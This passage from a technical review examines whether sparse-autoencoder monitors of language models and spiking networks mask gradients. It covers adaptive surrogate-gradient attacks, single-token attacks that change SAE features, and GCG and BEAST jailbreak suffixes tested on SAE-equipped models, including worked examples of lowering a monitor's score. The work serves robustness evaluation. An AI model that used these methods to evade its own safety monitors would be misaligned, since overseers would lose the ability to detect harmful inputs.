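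The width of an SAE might seem to cancel this advantage, given that k-winners-take-all has denser jumps in wider layers. But the theorem depends on how many units are active as well as on how many there are. Since $k = \gamma l$, its condition is the same as

$$k \ge C\,\frac{m}{\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$$

Up to a constant factor, the theorem requires the layer to have more active units than the input has values. The ResNet-18's first layer keeps about 6,500 of its 65,536 outputs, for an image of 3,072 values. Tillman and Mossing's SAE kept only 64 features, while activations in models of this kind have thousands of values. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to such an SAE. It also assumes random weights and no biases, which wouldn't hold for a trained SAE.

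A wide SAE may still have a feature close to switching at almost every point, because it has so many. If the distances to switching are spread evenly between 0 and 10, in some unit of activation, the nearest of 131,072 features will typically be about 0.00008 away, and the nearest of the twenty that a monitor reads will be about 0.5 away. With JumpReLU, a feature that the monitor doesn't read can switch without affecting the score, so only the second distance matters. This doesn't hold for a probe that reads every feature, or for top-k, where an unread feature can push out one that the monitor reads. The malicious-prompt detector for Llama-3.1-8B described earlier reads all 131,072, so its score could be nearly as jagged as the output of a k-winners-take-all network, although most of the jumps might be tiny.

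Training also limits the jumps in an SAE in a way that it doesn't in a classifier. When two units in a k-winners-take-all network change places, nothing in the training objective requires the next layer to receive similar inputs before and after. An SAE has to reconstruct its activation on both sides of a threshold. When JumpReLU feature $i$ switches on, the reconstruction moves by $\theta_i$ times its decoder direction $d_i$, while the activation itself has hardly moved. The distance between the two reconstructions can't exceed the sum of their errors, so

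$$\theta_i \lVert d_i \rVert \le e_{\text{off}} + e_{\text{on}}$$

where the errors are the lengths of $x - \hat{x}$ just before and just after the switch. An SAE that reconstructs perfectly could have no jumps at all.

In practice the bound is loose. If an SAE misses 10% of the activation's squared length, the error is about 32% of the activation's length, and the bound allows a single jump of up to 63% of that length. The bound also does not account for the probe, which can give a large readout weight to a feature with a small jump. It applies only where the SAE reconstructs well, and an attacker may move the activation to places unlike anything in the training data.

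The biggest difference is that averaging takes much less compute against an SAE monitor. Tramèr and colleagues had to run a whole network for every noisy copy, whereas an attacker on an SAE monitor can run the language model once and add the noise to the activation. If the monitor reads twenty JumpReLU features of an activation with 4,096 numbers, computing their pre-activations for 20,000 noisy copies takes about 1.6 billion multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion for Llama-3.1-8B to process a single token.

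For a weighted sum of JumpReLU features, the attacker can compute the gradient of the averaged score without sampling. Gaussian noise on the activation gives Gaussian noise on each pre-activation, so the formula for the smoothed slope, $\Phi(a) + (\theta/\sigma)\varphi(a)$, applies exactly to each feature. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on the activation times the length of that feature's encoder weights. Multiplying each slope by the feature's readout weight and encoder weights, then summing over features, gives the gradient, including the contribution from the jumps. This method doesn't work for a deep network of jumps, because the noise is no longer Gaussian after the first layer, or for top-k, because whether one feature is on depends on all the others.

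## Networks made of step functions: how the stand-in gradient changes measured robustness

A tester can average exactly over the jumps in a single SAE layer, but can't do so in a deep network and must use a stand-in for the gradient, called a surrogate. Spiking neural networks are the extreme case. Every unit outputs a 0 or a 1, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and every gradient attack needs a surrogate. The network doesn't use the surrogate to make predictions, so researchers can attack one fixed network with several surrogates and see how much its measured robustness changes.

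A spiking neuron works in time steps. In a common version, its membrane potential $V$ and its output $s$ are

$$V(t+1) = \lambda\,R(t) + (1-\lambda)\,I(t+1), \qquad s(t+1) = H\left(V(t+1) - V_{th}\right)$$

$I$ is the weighted sum of the incoming signals. $R$ is the potential left over from the previous step, which is zero if the neuron has just fired. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a threshold of 1, a constant input of 1.6 gives potentials of 0.8, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.2, so the neuron outputs 0, 1, 0, 1. Any constant input from 1.4 to 1.9 produces the same four outputs, so an attacker who adjusts the input within that range sees no change in the output.

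Researchers train these networks by replacing the derivative of the step with a bump centred on the threshold, much as the builders of JumpReLU SAEs do for their thresholds. A popular bump is

$$g(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\right)^2\right]}$$

where $x$ is the distance from the threshold and $\alpha$ sets the sharpness. A sharp bump is close to the true derivative but almost zero for most neurons. A flat one reaches more neurons but describes the step less accurately. It can even point the wrong way: *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) shows that a surrogate and the true derivative can have opposite signs, using smooth units for which a true derivative exists.

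### One network, several surrogates

Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, found that the success of white-box attacks on spiking networks depends heavily on the surrogate gradient, even after adversarial training. Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, trained a spiking ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with a single gradient step at a budget of 8/255. The attack succeeded 27.20% of the time with a narrow rectangular surrogate, 52.36% with the surrogate used in training, and 79.56% with one they designed.

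Their design starts from the neuron's step function. They compare its output at two points on either side of the current potential, then average over random distances between the points. If those distances follow a normal distribution, the average is a bell curve:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{(u-V_{th})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the neuron's potential. The bump is also the slope of a step averaged over Gaussian noise. Lun and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the measured spread of the potentials, so the bump is wider where potentials vary more. They also shift it right by $0.5\sigma$, because most potentials lie below the threshold and would otherwise dominate the gradient.

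An attack with many steps can make up for a mediocre surrogate. On the same network, PGD at 8/255 succeeded 99.81% of the time with the training surrogate and 100% with the new one. But after adversarial training, the rates were 28.23% and 62.16%. A sufficiently bad surrogate can make even PGD fail on an undefended network. With an earlier method that differentiates with respect to each neuron's average firing rate, PGD fooled a spiking transformer on only 2.84% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 99.89% with the training surrogate.

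### A surrogate that adapts to each neuron

Lun and colleagues' surrogate uses statistics from many images. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, adjust the sharpness separately for every neuron, time step and image while the attack runs. They begin by measuring how far a surrogate has vanished at a distance $x$ from the threshold:

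$$G(x) = \int_{-|x|}^{|x|} g(t)\,dt$$

The bump has a total area of 1, so $G$ is the fraction of that area closer to the threshold than the neuron is. For the bump above with $\alpha = 2$, $G$ is 0.36 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.96 at a distance of 5. For the true derivative of a step, $G$ is 1 at every distance except zero.

The attacker chooses a ceiling $A$ for the average of $G$ and wants the sharpest bump that respects it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove that $G$ is concave, which means that the average of $G$ is never more than $G$ at the average distance. It is therefore enough to set

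$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{\text{average distance from the threshold}}$$

where $\omega$ depends only on $A$ and the shape of the bump. For the bump above and $A = 0.87$, $\omega$ is about 3.07. A neuron that is typically 0.1 from its threshold gets a sharpness of 31, and one that is typically 1 away gets 3.1. At those typical distances, the slopes are about 0.63 and 0.063. The slope falls in proportion to the distance, so distant neurons still send the attacker a signal.

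In practice the attack keeps a running average of each neuron's distance, plus a margin for how much that distance varies. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also changed the search. PGD moves every pixel by the same amount, even when its gradient is unreliable. Their version divides the average of each pixel's recent gradients by their recent size, so a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign moves little. It also caps each pixel's movement at every step.

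They mainly tested a 19-layer spiking residual network on CIFAR-10, trained with four kinds of adversarial training. The table gives attack success rates at a budget of 8/255 after 100 steps. Auto-PGD is a standard version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Training | Training surrogate, Auto-PGD | Adaptive surrogate, Auto-PGD | Adaptive surrogate, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.38% | 84.06% | 88.44% |
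| With a penalty on the weights | 70.81% | 81.49% | 86.44% |
| With a penalty for dense gradients | 60.82% | 73.76% | 77.00% |
| TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy and robustness | 66.27% | 75.91% | 79.56% |

The first network withstood 24.6% of the attacks in the ordinary test and 11.6% in the strongest one. Across the four rows, the share of attacks withstood fell by 39% to 54%. Changing the surrogate accounts for most of the drop. When used with the training surrogate, the new search did not improve the attack, which succeeded 75.11% of the time on the first network.

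Part of the gain comes from tuning. The training surrogate is a triangle, and when Wang, Zhao and colleagues searched for the best single sharpness for that shape, the success rate on the first network rose from 75.11% to 81.07%. The adaptive version, which lets the sharpness vary by neuron, raised it to 89.53%. The adaptive version also did better with each of the four other shapes they tested.

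The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, where success on the first kind of network rose from 88.22% to 93.19%. On CIFAR10-DVS, a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera, it rose from 36.10% to 49.10%.

Attack success rates differed most between methods on a network whose neurons have no reset and learn a separate threshold for each time step. Attacks succeeded 43.43% of the time with a competing method derived for a different kind of neuron, 78.62% with the training surrogate and 98.56% with the adaptive surrogate. A tester using only the first method would have concluded that the network withstood more than half of all attacks, although it withstood fewer than 2% of those made with the adaptive surrogate.

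A poor surrogate can also reverse a comparison between networks. With the training surrogate and the new search, attacks succeeded 75.11% of the time on the 19-layer network and 71.76% on a 43-layer one, so the deeper network looked slightly more robust. With the adaptive surrogate, the rates were 88.44% and 91.43%, so the deeper network was the weaker one.

There is also no reliable ranking of surrogates. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that Lun and colleagues' design did worse than the training surrogate. They suggest that running PGD for only ten steps, as earlier studies did, favored methods that make fast early progress. That may not be the whole explanation, because in Lun and colleagues' own tests, their design also beat the training surrogate under Auto-PGD on an adversarially trained network, by 71.92% to 41.39%.

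The 88.44% success rate is a lower bound on how often the first network can be fooled. The attack was still improving after 100 steps and began to level off only at around 1,000. A larger margin in the running average raised the success rate to 89.30%. The published comparisons also don't include a gradient-free attack, which would be the natural way to check a method that still relies on an approximate gradient.

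Lun and colleagues ran that check on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. At a budget of 2/255, PGD with their surrogate gradient fooled the network only 10.68% of the time, while the Square attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores, fooled it 44.79% of the time. They attribute PGD's weak result to the network having been trained against PGD at the same budget. But a network that was robust at 2/255 would have withstood the random search too. The training seems to have made the network more resistant to attacks using that gradient than to small changes in general, as happened with thermometer encoding. At 8/255, PGD was again the stronger attack, as is normal, with a success rate of 62.16% compared with 56.54% for Square.

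### Neurons near their thresholds

Several defences for spiking networks deliberately make the gradient sparser or smaller. These defences are hard to evaluate because moving a neuron away from its threshold has two effects. Flipping the neuron takes a larger change, which is real protection. The surrogate's slope at the neuron also shrinks, which weakens gradient-based attacks whether or not the network is safer.

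Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, penalise the share of neurons whose potentials fall inside the surrogate's non-zero range. Without adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 network kept 20.55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 8.55% for the best earlier method in their comparison. For example, if a layer's potentials have a standard deviation of 1 and the surrogate reaches 1 on either side of the threshold, moving the average potential from 1 below the threshold to 2 below cuts the share of neurons with a gradient from 48% to 16%. An attacker who doubles the surrogate's reach raises it to 50%. The neurons are still farther from their thresholds, so some protection may remain, but the smaller gradient does not hinder an attacker who can choose the surrogate. However, Jiang and colleagues report that their gains held across different surrogates.

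In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalize every neuron within a set distance of its threshold. They also add random noise to the potentials, so that a small change shifts the probability of firing instead of flipping the output. Their method reduced the number of neurons near the threshold by about 40%.

They offer two theoretical arguments. The first is that a neuron near its threshold flips more easily. With random disturbances of standard deviation 0.1, a neuron 0.1 from its threshold flips 16% of the time and one 0.3 away flips 0.13% of the time. This argument is sound and applies to the real network. The second uses the size of the gradient to bound the damage an attack can do, but its proof assumes a continuously differentiable network. A spiking network isn't continuously differentiable, and the gradient comes from the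 surrogate, so a smaller gradient doesn't limit the damage an attack can do to the real network.

The measured gains shrink as the attack gets longer. Without adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network kept 11.67% accuracy after 7 steps of PGD, 1.52% after 20 and 0.45% after 40. With adversarial training, it kept 20.11% after 40 steps, compared with 12.93% for adversarial training alone. Accuracy was still falling at 40 steps.

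Testing the distance penalty and the noise separately on CIFAR-100 gave less support to the idea that distance from the threshold is what matters. In a network with regularised adversarial training, the distance penalty alone lowered accuracy under 40-step PGD from 6.9% to 6.2%. Noise alone raised it to 9.1%, and both together raised it to 9.3%. The gain from noise may be partly masking, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not average over the noise in these tests. They did so in some other tests, but over only three draws, while Popovic and colleagues used 25. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report neither an adaptive surrogate nor a gradient-free attack, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is real.

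Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, report that a spiking ResNet with no defence kept 40.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 22.71% for an adversarially trained network from earlier work. The spiking network's accuracy on clean images was much lower, at 73.34% against 92.69%. Luu and Luu attribute its robustness to its naturally sparse gradients. To support this, they replaced max pooling, which passes a gradient only to the largest value in each patch, with average pooling, which passes one to every value. The gradient became denser and accuracy under PGD fell to 33.29%.

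Masking would produce the same pattern, since a denser gradient gives the attacker better directions. Luu and Luu checked that the gradients kept a stable size, but that check can't rule out masking, because Inception v3's misleading gradients were larger than normal. They attacked with a single gradient step and with seven steps of PGD. They acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced the results and call for stronger attacks on networks with very sparse gradients. A useful test would keep max pooling on the forward pass but use average pooling's gradient on the backward pass. A sharp drop in accuracy would show that the sparse gradient had kept the original attacks from finding fooling images.

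The third row of the table above gives the best evidence that sparse gradients can accompany real robustness. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested a network trained with a penalty for dense gradients, and it kept most of its advantage over plain adversarial training under the stronger attack. Its attack success rate was 14.6 points lower in the ordinary test and 11.4 points lower in the strongest one. On CIFAR-100 the advantage stayed at about 5.5 points. The ordinary test overstated the network's robustness but correctly showed that the penalty helped.

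### What carries over to a sparse autoencoder

JumpReLU's default gradient leaves out the step, which amounts to using a surrogate gradient of zero width. To include the step, a tester must choose a width, and the adaptive rule is a reasonable way to do so.

In the three-feature monitor from the discussion of switching distances, the ordinary gradient attack missed feature C at a budget of 0.2. Adding the adaptive bump, with each feature's current distance from its threshold and the same $\omega$ of 3.07, makes the gradient about 1.5 along C's encoder weights, compared with 1.3 for A and 0.1 for B. A single step of length 0.2 then moves the activation by 0.15 in C's direction. This exceeds the 0.125 needed to switch C on, so C switches on and the score falls by about 3.2.

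The size of the effect in spiking networks doesn't carry over so easily to SAE monitors. An attack on a spiking network has to approximate the gradient at every layer and time step. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) shows, for smooth units trained with a surrogate, that errors in the gradient's size and direction build up with depth. An SAE monitor with a linear probe needs only one approximation, which should make it easier to test. But all these attacks changed pixels by small amounts, which an attacker who types text can't do.

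In Lun and colleagues' experiments, the choice among four surrogates changed PGD's success on the ordinary ResNet-18 by less than 8 points at 8/255, but by 34 points on the adversarially trained one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out that adversarial training usually generates its attacks with 5 to 10 steps of PGD and the same surrogate used to train the network, and they found these attacks far too weak. A developer who uses JumpReLU's default gradient both to train a monitor against attacks and to test it could also be relying on attacks that are too weak.

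## Robustness experiments on sparse autoencoders

Two groups have attacked SAEs by changing a language model's input text, the only thing a user trying to get past a monitor can change. Their conclusions seem to conflict. Li and colleagues found that replacing one token is often enough to change which of an SAE's features activate, and they doubt that SAEs are ready for use in monitoring. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that inserting SAEs into language models made the models harder to attack, and they state that gradient masking isn't the reason.

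Both groups can be right because they measured different things. Li and colleagues examined the SAE's features, which a monitor reads. Saiyed and colleagues replaced the language model's original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, then counted how often the model complied with harmful requests. An SAE's features could be easy to change even if its reconstruction disrupts an attack on the model.

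### Changing features with one token

Li and colleagues tried to change the whole set of active features in population-level attacks, and to switch one chosen feature on or off in individual-level attacks. Either kind could be untargeted, which means moving away from the original text's features, or targeted, which means moving towards the features of an unrelated text. In all four settings, they could replace one token or add one at the end.

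The experiments measure population-level success by concept overlap, the share of the strongest features that two texts have in common. For example, if two texts share 15 of their 50 strongest features, the overlap is 30%.

The experiments covered JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with between 16,000 and 131,000 features, and a top-k SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. The texts were harmful instructions, news headlines, film reviews and sentences about art and science. For each combination of texts, model and SAE, Li and colleagues chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts with little initial overlap.

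A single token reduced a text's overlap with its own original features from 100% to roughly 20–30%. In the targeted setting, one token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. Attacks on single features succeeded for over 60% of the features chosen, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. They consistently failed only in the untargeted setting, when the aim was to switch on the features that responded least to the original text. Li and colleagues think many of those features are dead, meaning no input activates them.

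These rates probably understate what an attacker could do. They are averages over every position in the text, and an attacker would use whichever position worked best. Li and colleagues also limited the search to what one GPU could handle.

### Whether the meaning changed too

A change in an SAE's features is a fault only if the text still means much the same. In one published example, the headline "Federated sales decline in August" had a 27.1% feature overlap with a sports headline, and replacing "sales" with "defenses" raised the overlap to 61.3%. But sports reports often discuss defences, so the overlap should rise somewhat even with an accurate SAE.

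Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the language models' raw activations to recognise a general property of each set of texts, such as whether an instruction was harmful. On 600 altered texts per probe, the share that the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 points for harmful instructions. The general property was therefore still easy to read from the raw activations after the features had changed.

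The experiment doesn't show that a probe on raw activations is the more robust monitor, because Li and colleagues attacked only the SAE's features, not the probes. They also didn't run a probe on the SAE's features. A monitor that reads twenty features might have relied on ones that the attack didn't change, so harmful instructions might not have got past it.

In the second check, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 harmless variants of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original features fell to between 66% and 73%, although none of the individual features under test switched on or off. So about a third of the strongest features can change without an attacker, but switching a particular feature took a deliberate search.

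### JumpReLU against top-k

The synonym test gives the clearest results by type of SAE. Overlap fell to 66.2% for the top-k SAE on Llama 3 8B and to 68.7% for a JumpReLU SAE of the same width on Gemma 2 9B. The four JumpReLU SAEs ranged from 68.7% to 73.4%, a wider spread than the 2.5-point gap between the top-k SAE and the nearest JumpReLU SAE. Under attack, the overall pattern was much the same for every model and SAE.

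That is weak evidence that the types are equally fragile, because the top-k SAE was also the only one on a Llama model, and Li and colleagues chose the text pairs separately for each SAE. A fair comparison would require several SAE types trained on the same activations.

The attack's success on JumpReLU SAEs is also weak evidence about whether the jump misleads testers, because the attack largely avoided the jump. At the population level, Li and colleagues computed gradients from the similarity between two vectors of pre-activations, so they had a useful gradient for every feature, active or not. They used the actual sets of active features only to choose among the candidates they had found with the gradient.

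At the individual level, the published formula for the gradient uses the thresholded values, so a feature that is off would get no gradient of its own. But the search chose among candidates by the feature's rank. In one example, replacing "bounce" with "estate" in a headline about Google's shares moved a feature from rank 9,715 to rank 9. Such ranks must come from pre-activations, because nearly all the thresholded values are tied at zero. The search could therefore favor candidates that brought a feature closer to switching on, long before the feature crossed its threshold.

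The high success rates show that fooling inputs exist and that a tester who looks at pre-activations can find them. Running the same attack with thresholded values throughout would show whether a tester who relied on JumpReLU's default gradient would also have found them, and any drop in success would directly measure the masking.

### Running a language model on the reconstruction

Saiyed and colleagues studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. They used about 218 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and two attacks that add a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the request. The attacks were GCG, which uses the gradient to guide its search, and BEAST, which uses only the model's outputs.

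The main experiment covered six models, each with one SAE inserted at an intermediate layer. With GCG, median attack success fell from 55.0% without the SAE to 19.05% with it. With BEAST, it fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how these results were produced. According to the text and the main table, the attacker built each suffix against the model under test, with the SAE in place. According to the main figure's caption, the attacker built the suffixes on the undefended model and then transferred them. The difference matters a great deal for masking, because building a suffix on the undefended model involves no gradient through the SAE.

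The model-by-model results in the appendix support the text. For BEAST, direct attacks on the models with SAEs have a median of exactly 9.7%, compared with 10.15% for transferred suffixes. For GCG, the medians are 20.0% for direct attacks and 13.85% for transferred ones. The headline GCG figure of 19.05% is close to the direct result but doesn't match it. The median for the undefended models, 53.2%, also differs slightly from the figure in the text.

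The table gives the GCG results for each model, along with the success rate of the same requests without any suffix.

| Model | No SAE: plain request | No SAE: direct attack | SAE: plain request | SAE: transferred suffix | SAE: direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8% | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6% | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8% | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
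| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6% | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

### The case that the gain is real

Saiyed and colleagues argue that the robustness gain can't come from gradient masking because the attacker has full access to the gradient, which passes through the SAE at every step. They write the SAE's encoder as a plain ReLU and call the system fully differentiable.

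That isn't accurate for the Gemma models. Their SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe in *Gemma Scope* (2024) as JumpReLU SAEs with a separate learned threshold for every feature. A gradient flows back through them, but it leaves out the step at each threshold. If the experiment's code applied a plain ReLU to Gemma Scope's weights, every feature between zero and its threshold would switch on, and the SAE would no longer be the one that was trained. Even when a gradient flows, it can mislead, as Inception v3's did after single-step adversarial training.

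Although BEAST uses no gradients and so can't be weakened by bad ones, its results reveal little about the SAEs' resistance to attack, because it hardly worked as an attack here. Adding a BEAST suffix to harmful requests lowered their median success rate from 25.6% to 19.35% on the undefended models, and from 13.1% to 9.7% with the SAEs in place. The SAEs roughly halved the median success rate whether or not the requests had a suffix.

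Success on plain requests also fell by about half. These requests involve no gradient search, so misleading gradients can't explain the drop. The SAE evidently changes how most of these models respond to harmful requests. They may refuse more often, or the imperfect reconstruction may make their answers too poor for a judge to count as harmful. Llama 3.1 8B, however, complied with more plain requests after the SAE was inserted.

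Saiyed and colleagues also tested 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts, and the gain in robustness depended on how they measured success. The average attack success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% with HarmBench's own classifier and from 44.8% to 41.4% with WildGuard, another classifier. It rose from 96.0% to 96.9% when they counted every response without a recognisable refusal as a success. The confidence intervals overlap in all three cases.

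The Gemma results give the best support for a real gain in robustness. On all three Gemma models, the direct attack succeeded more often than the transferred suffix, as is normal. On Gemma 2 9B, the direct attack raised the success rate from 1.8% for plain requests to 38.1%, so the gradient through a JumpReLU SAE was clearly of some use. That rate was still well below the 77.3% on the undefended model.

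### The case for masking

On both Llama models, the order is reversed. Suffixes built on the undefended 8B model succeeded 22.5% of the time against the version with an SAE, while suffixes built against that version succeeded 14.2% of the time. On the 70B model, the figures were 18.1% and 5.5%. A black-box attack beating a white-box one is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. The difference is about two standard errors on the 8B model and three and a half on the 70B model, so chance probably doesn't explain it, at least on the 70B model.

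With the SAE in place, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 26.1% of plain requests but only 14.2% of requests with a suffix designed to make it comply. Because the direct attack did worse than no attack, its success rate can't be a good measure of what the model can withstand.

Masking is only one possible cause. The search minimises a loss as a proxy for compliance, and judges then decide whether the final answer is harmful. With an SAE in place, a suffix might reduce the loss without producing a harmful answer.

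Results on the 70B model also provide some evidence that the gradient was usable. Suffixes built through the SAE succeeded 42.7% of the time when Saiyed and colleagues tested them on the undefended model, almost the same as the 43.1% for suffixes built directly on that model. A search with a useless gradient wouldn't have produced suffixes that effective. But the search still missed some suffixes that worked against the SAE version, as the transferred suffixes show.

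Measurements taken during the search could mean either that the model is really harder to fool with the SAE or that the search got stuck. Either would raise the attack's loss, which ended 31% higher with the SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and 62% higher on Gemma 2 9B. Successive gradients also became more alike. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients have the same direction, rose from 0.50 to 0.80 on the Llama model. Saiyed and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the search stagnated because a bottleneck in the SAE left it fewer directions to explore. However, their measure of how many directions the gradient used fell by 9% on the Llama model and didn't change significantly on the Gemma model.

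In their most direct check, they ran GCG for 1,500 steps instead of 500 on 50 requests. They built the suffixes on the undefended models and tested them against the SAE versions, where success stayed at 34% on Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 10% to 4% on Gemma 2 9B. They conclude that longer optimisation doesn't easily overcome the defence.

But the extra steps in that comparison went into attacking the undefended model. The suffixes built against the SAE versions did improve when the search ran for 1,500 steps instead of 500. When Saiyed and colleagues tried these suffixes on the undefended models, success rose from 32% to 38% for Gemma and from 24% to 64% (12 requests to 32) for Llama. The Llama search was therefore far from finished at 500 steps, the length used for all the headline GCG figures. The paper doesn't report how often the 1,500-step suffixes succeeded against the SAE versions they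 were built for, which would settle the matter.

Saiyed and colleagues also report that SAEs reduce transfer between models. The median success rate of GCG suffixes transferred from one model to another was 8.75% without SAEs and 2.65% with them. But every undefended model complied with at least 13.8% of requests with no suffix. A typical transferred suffix therefore lowered the success rate even without an SAE, which left little transfer for the SAE to reduce.

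A simple correction is to give each model the success rate of the best method anyone tried on it, including the plain request. This raises the median with SAEs in place from 20.0% to 25.0%, about half the median for the undefended models, which stays at 53.2%. The 25.0% is still a lower bound, because none of these methods was a converged attack on the SAE versions. Inserting SAEs probably makes most of the models harder to jailbreak, but the tests cannot support the claim that masking played no part.

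### Whether the jump is to blame

Jumps in the activation function probably didn't cause the trouble on the Llama models. The trouble doesn't appear on the Gemma models, whose SAEs certainly contain jumps, and the Llama SAEs may not contain any. The layers of the Llama SAEs match those in Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Goodfire doesn't name an activation function there, but gives as its starting point an Anthropic design from April 2024, three months before the JumpReLU SAE paper. The Llama SAEs therefore likely use a plain ReLU.

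The Mistral SAE was probably also a ReLU design. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes what appears to be the same SAE, trained with a penalty on feature strengths, as is usual with a plain ReLU. On the Mistral SAE, the direct attack beat the transferred one, 16.1% to 9.6%, but did no better than a plain request.

For the seventh model, Qwen2.5-7B, Saiyed and colleagues used the type of SAE introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024). It keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary from token to token, but each feature still cuts off abruptly. Direct attacks again succeeded more often than transferred ones, as is normal, at 38.2% versus 32.4%.

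All four models whose SAEs have a hard cut-off show the normal order, and the two that don't show it probably have SAEs without one. Seven models are too few to conclude that hard cut-offs are harmless, especially because the type of SAE varies with the language model family. But ReLU SAEs also leave most features without a gradient, so the Llama results could come from masking caused by sparsity. They could also come from a search that stopped too early.

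The jump does cause measurable trouble for tests that calculate guaranteed limits instead of searching for failures. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports upper and lower bounds on how far a model's behaviour can change when an SAE or a similar component replaces part of it. The gap between the bounds was wider for Gemma Scope SAEs than for a smooth component of similar size on GPT-2, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of bounding a discontinuous function. Loose bounds make it harder to prove that a system is safe, but unlike a failed gradient attack, they can't make an unsafe system look safe.

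### Sparsity, depth and damage

Saiyed and colleagues propose that sparsity explains the gain. They varied the number of active features per token on Gemma 2 9B and measured transfer in both directions.

| Active features per token | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix from undefended model, tried on SAE version | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |
| Suffix from SAE version, tried on undefended model | 26.0% | 18.1% | 28.8% | 35.8% | 43.8% |

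The success rate of attacks on the SAE version rises steadily as the SAE becomes less sparse. The effect was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, where attacks succeeded on 0.5% of about 218 requests (one request) with 32 or 64 active features and 2.3% (five requests) with 128 or 256.

Gradient masking can't explain this rise, because the attacker built those suffixes without using the SAE. For the same reason, the rise doesn't show how well the sparser SAEs would withstand a direct attack. Saiyed and colleagues didn't run direct attacks at different levels of sparsity.

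The jump could still give real protection, because a suffix that weakly activates many features loses its effect if those features stay below their thresholds. The effects of sparsity and thresholds are hard to separate here, since the penalty that makes a JumpReLU SAE sparser works partly by raising its thresholds. A sparser SAE in Gemma Scope therefore probably has bigger jumps as well as fewer active features.

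A third possible explanation is that the SAE damages the language model. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much worse a model predicts text when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations, and found that sparser SAEs do more harm. The harm is greatest in the residual stream, the main channel between layers, which is where Saiyed and colleagues inserted their SAEs. A suffix tuned closely to the original model could easily stop working when the activations become less accurate. Testing this would require measuring the model's ordinary performance and its response to plain requests at each level of sparsity.

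Results from SAEs at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B suggest that sparsity isn't the main factor. Transferred suffixes succeeded 22.5% of the time against Goodfire's SAE, which has 91 active features on average. Against the BatchTopK SAEs from the sparsity test with 64 and 128 active features, they succeeded 0.5% and 2.3% of the time. The success rate against Goodfire's SAE was thus about ten or more times higher at similar sparsity. The BatchTopK SAEs' hard cut-off may be part of the reason, but they also have twice as many features and different training data.

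A hard cut-off isn't enough by itself either. With BatchTopK SAEs from the same collection on Qwen2.5-7B, transferred suffixes never succeeded with the SAE at layer 7 but succeeded 59.6% of the time with it at layer 23, compared with 58.8% on the undefended model. On Gemma 2 9B, success rose from 0.9% with an SAE at layer 5 to 51.4% at layer 35. Saiyed and colleagues suggest that an early SAE interrupts the attack before its features have fully formed. The results also fit the damage explanation, because an early reconstruction error passes through more layers in which it can grow.

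An SAE can also help to defend a language model without putting a threshold in its path. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, use one to find features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request. They then shift those features back by a fixed amount $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, and add the reconstruction error to the result. With $x$ for the activation and $f$ for its features, the new activation is

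$$x' = W_{dec}(f + \alpha v) + b_{dec} + \left(x - W_{dec}f - b_{dec}\right) = x + \alpha W_{dec}v$$

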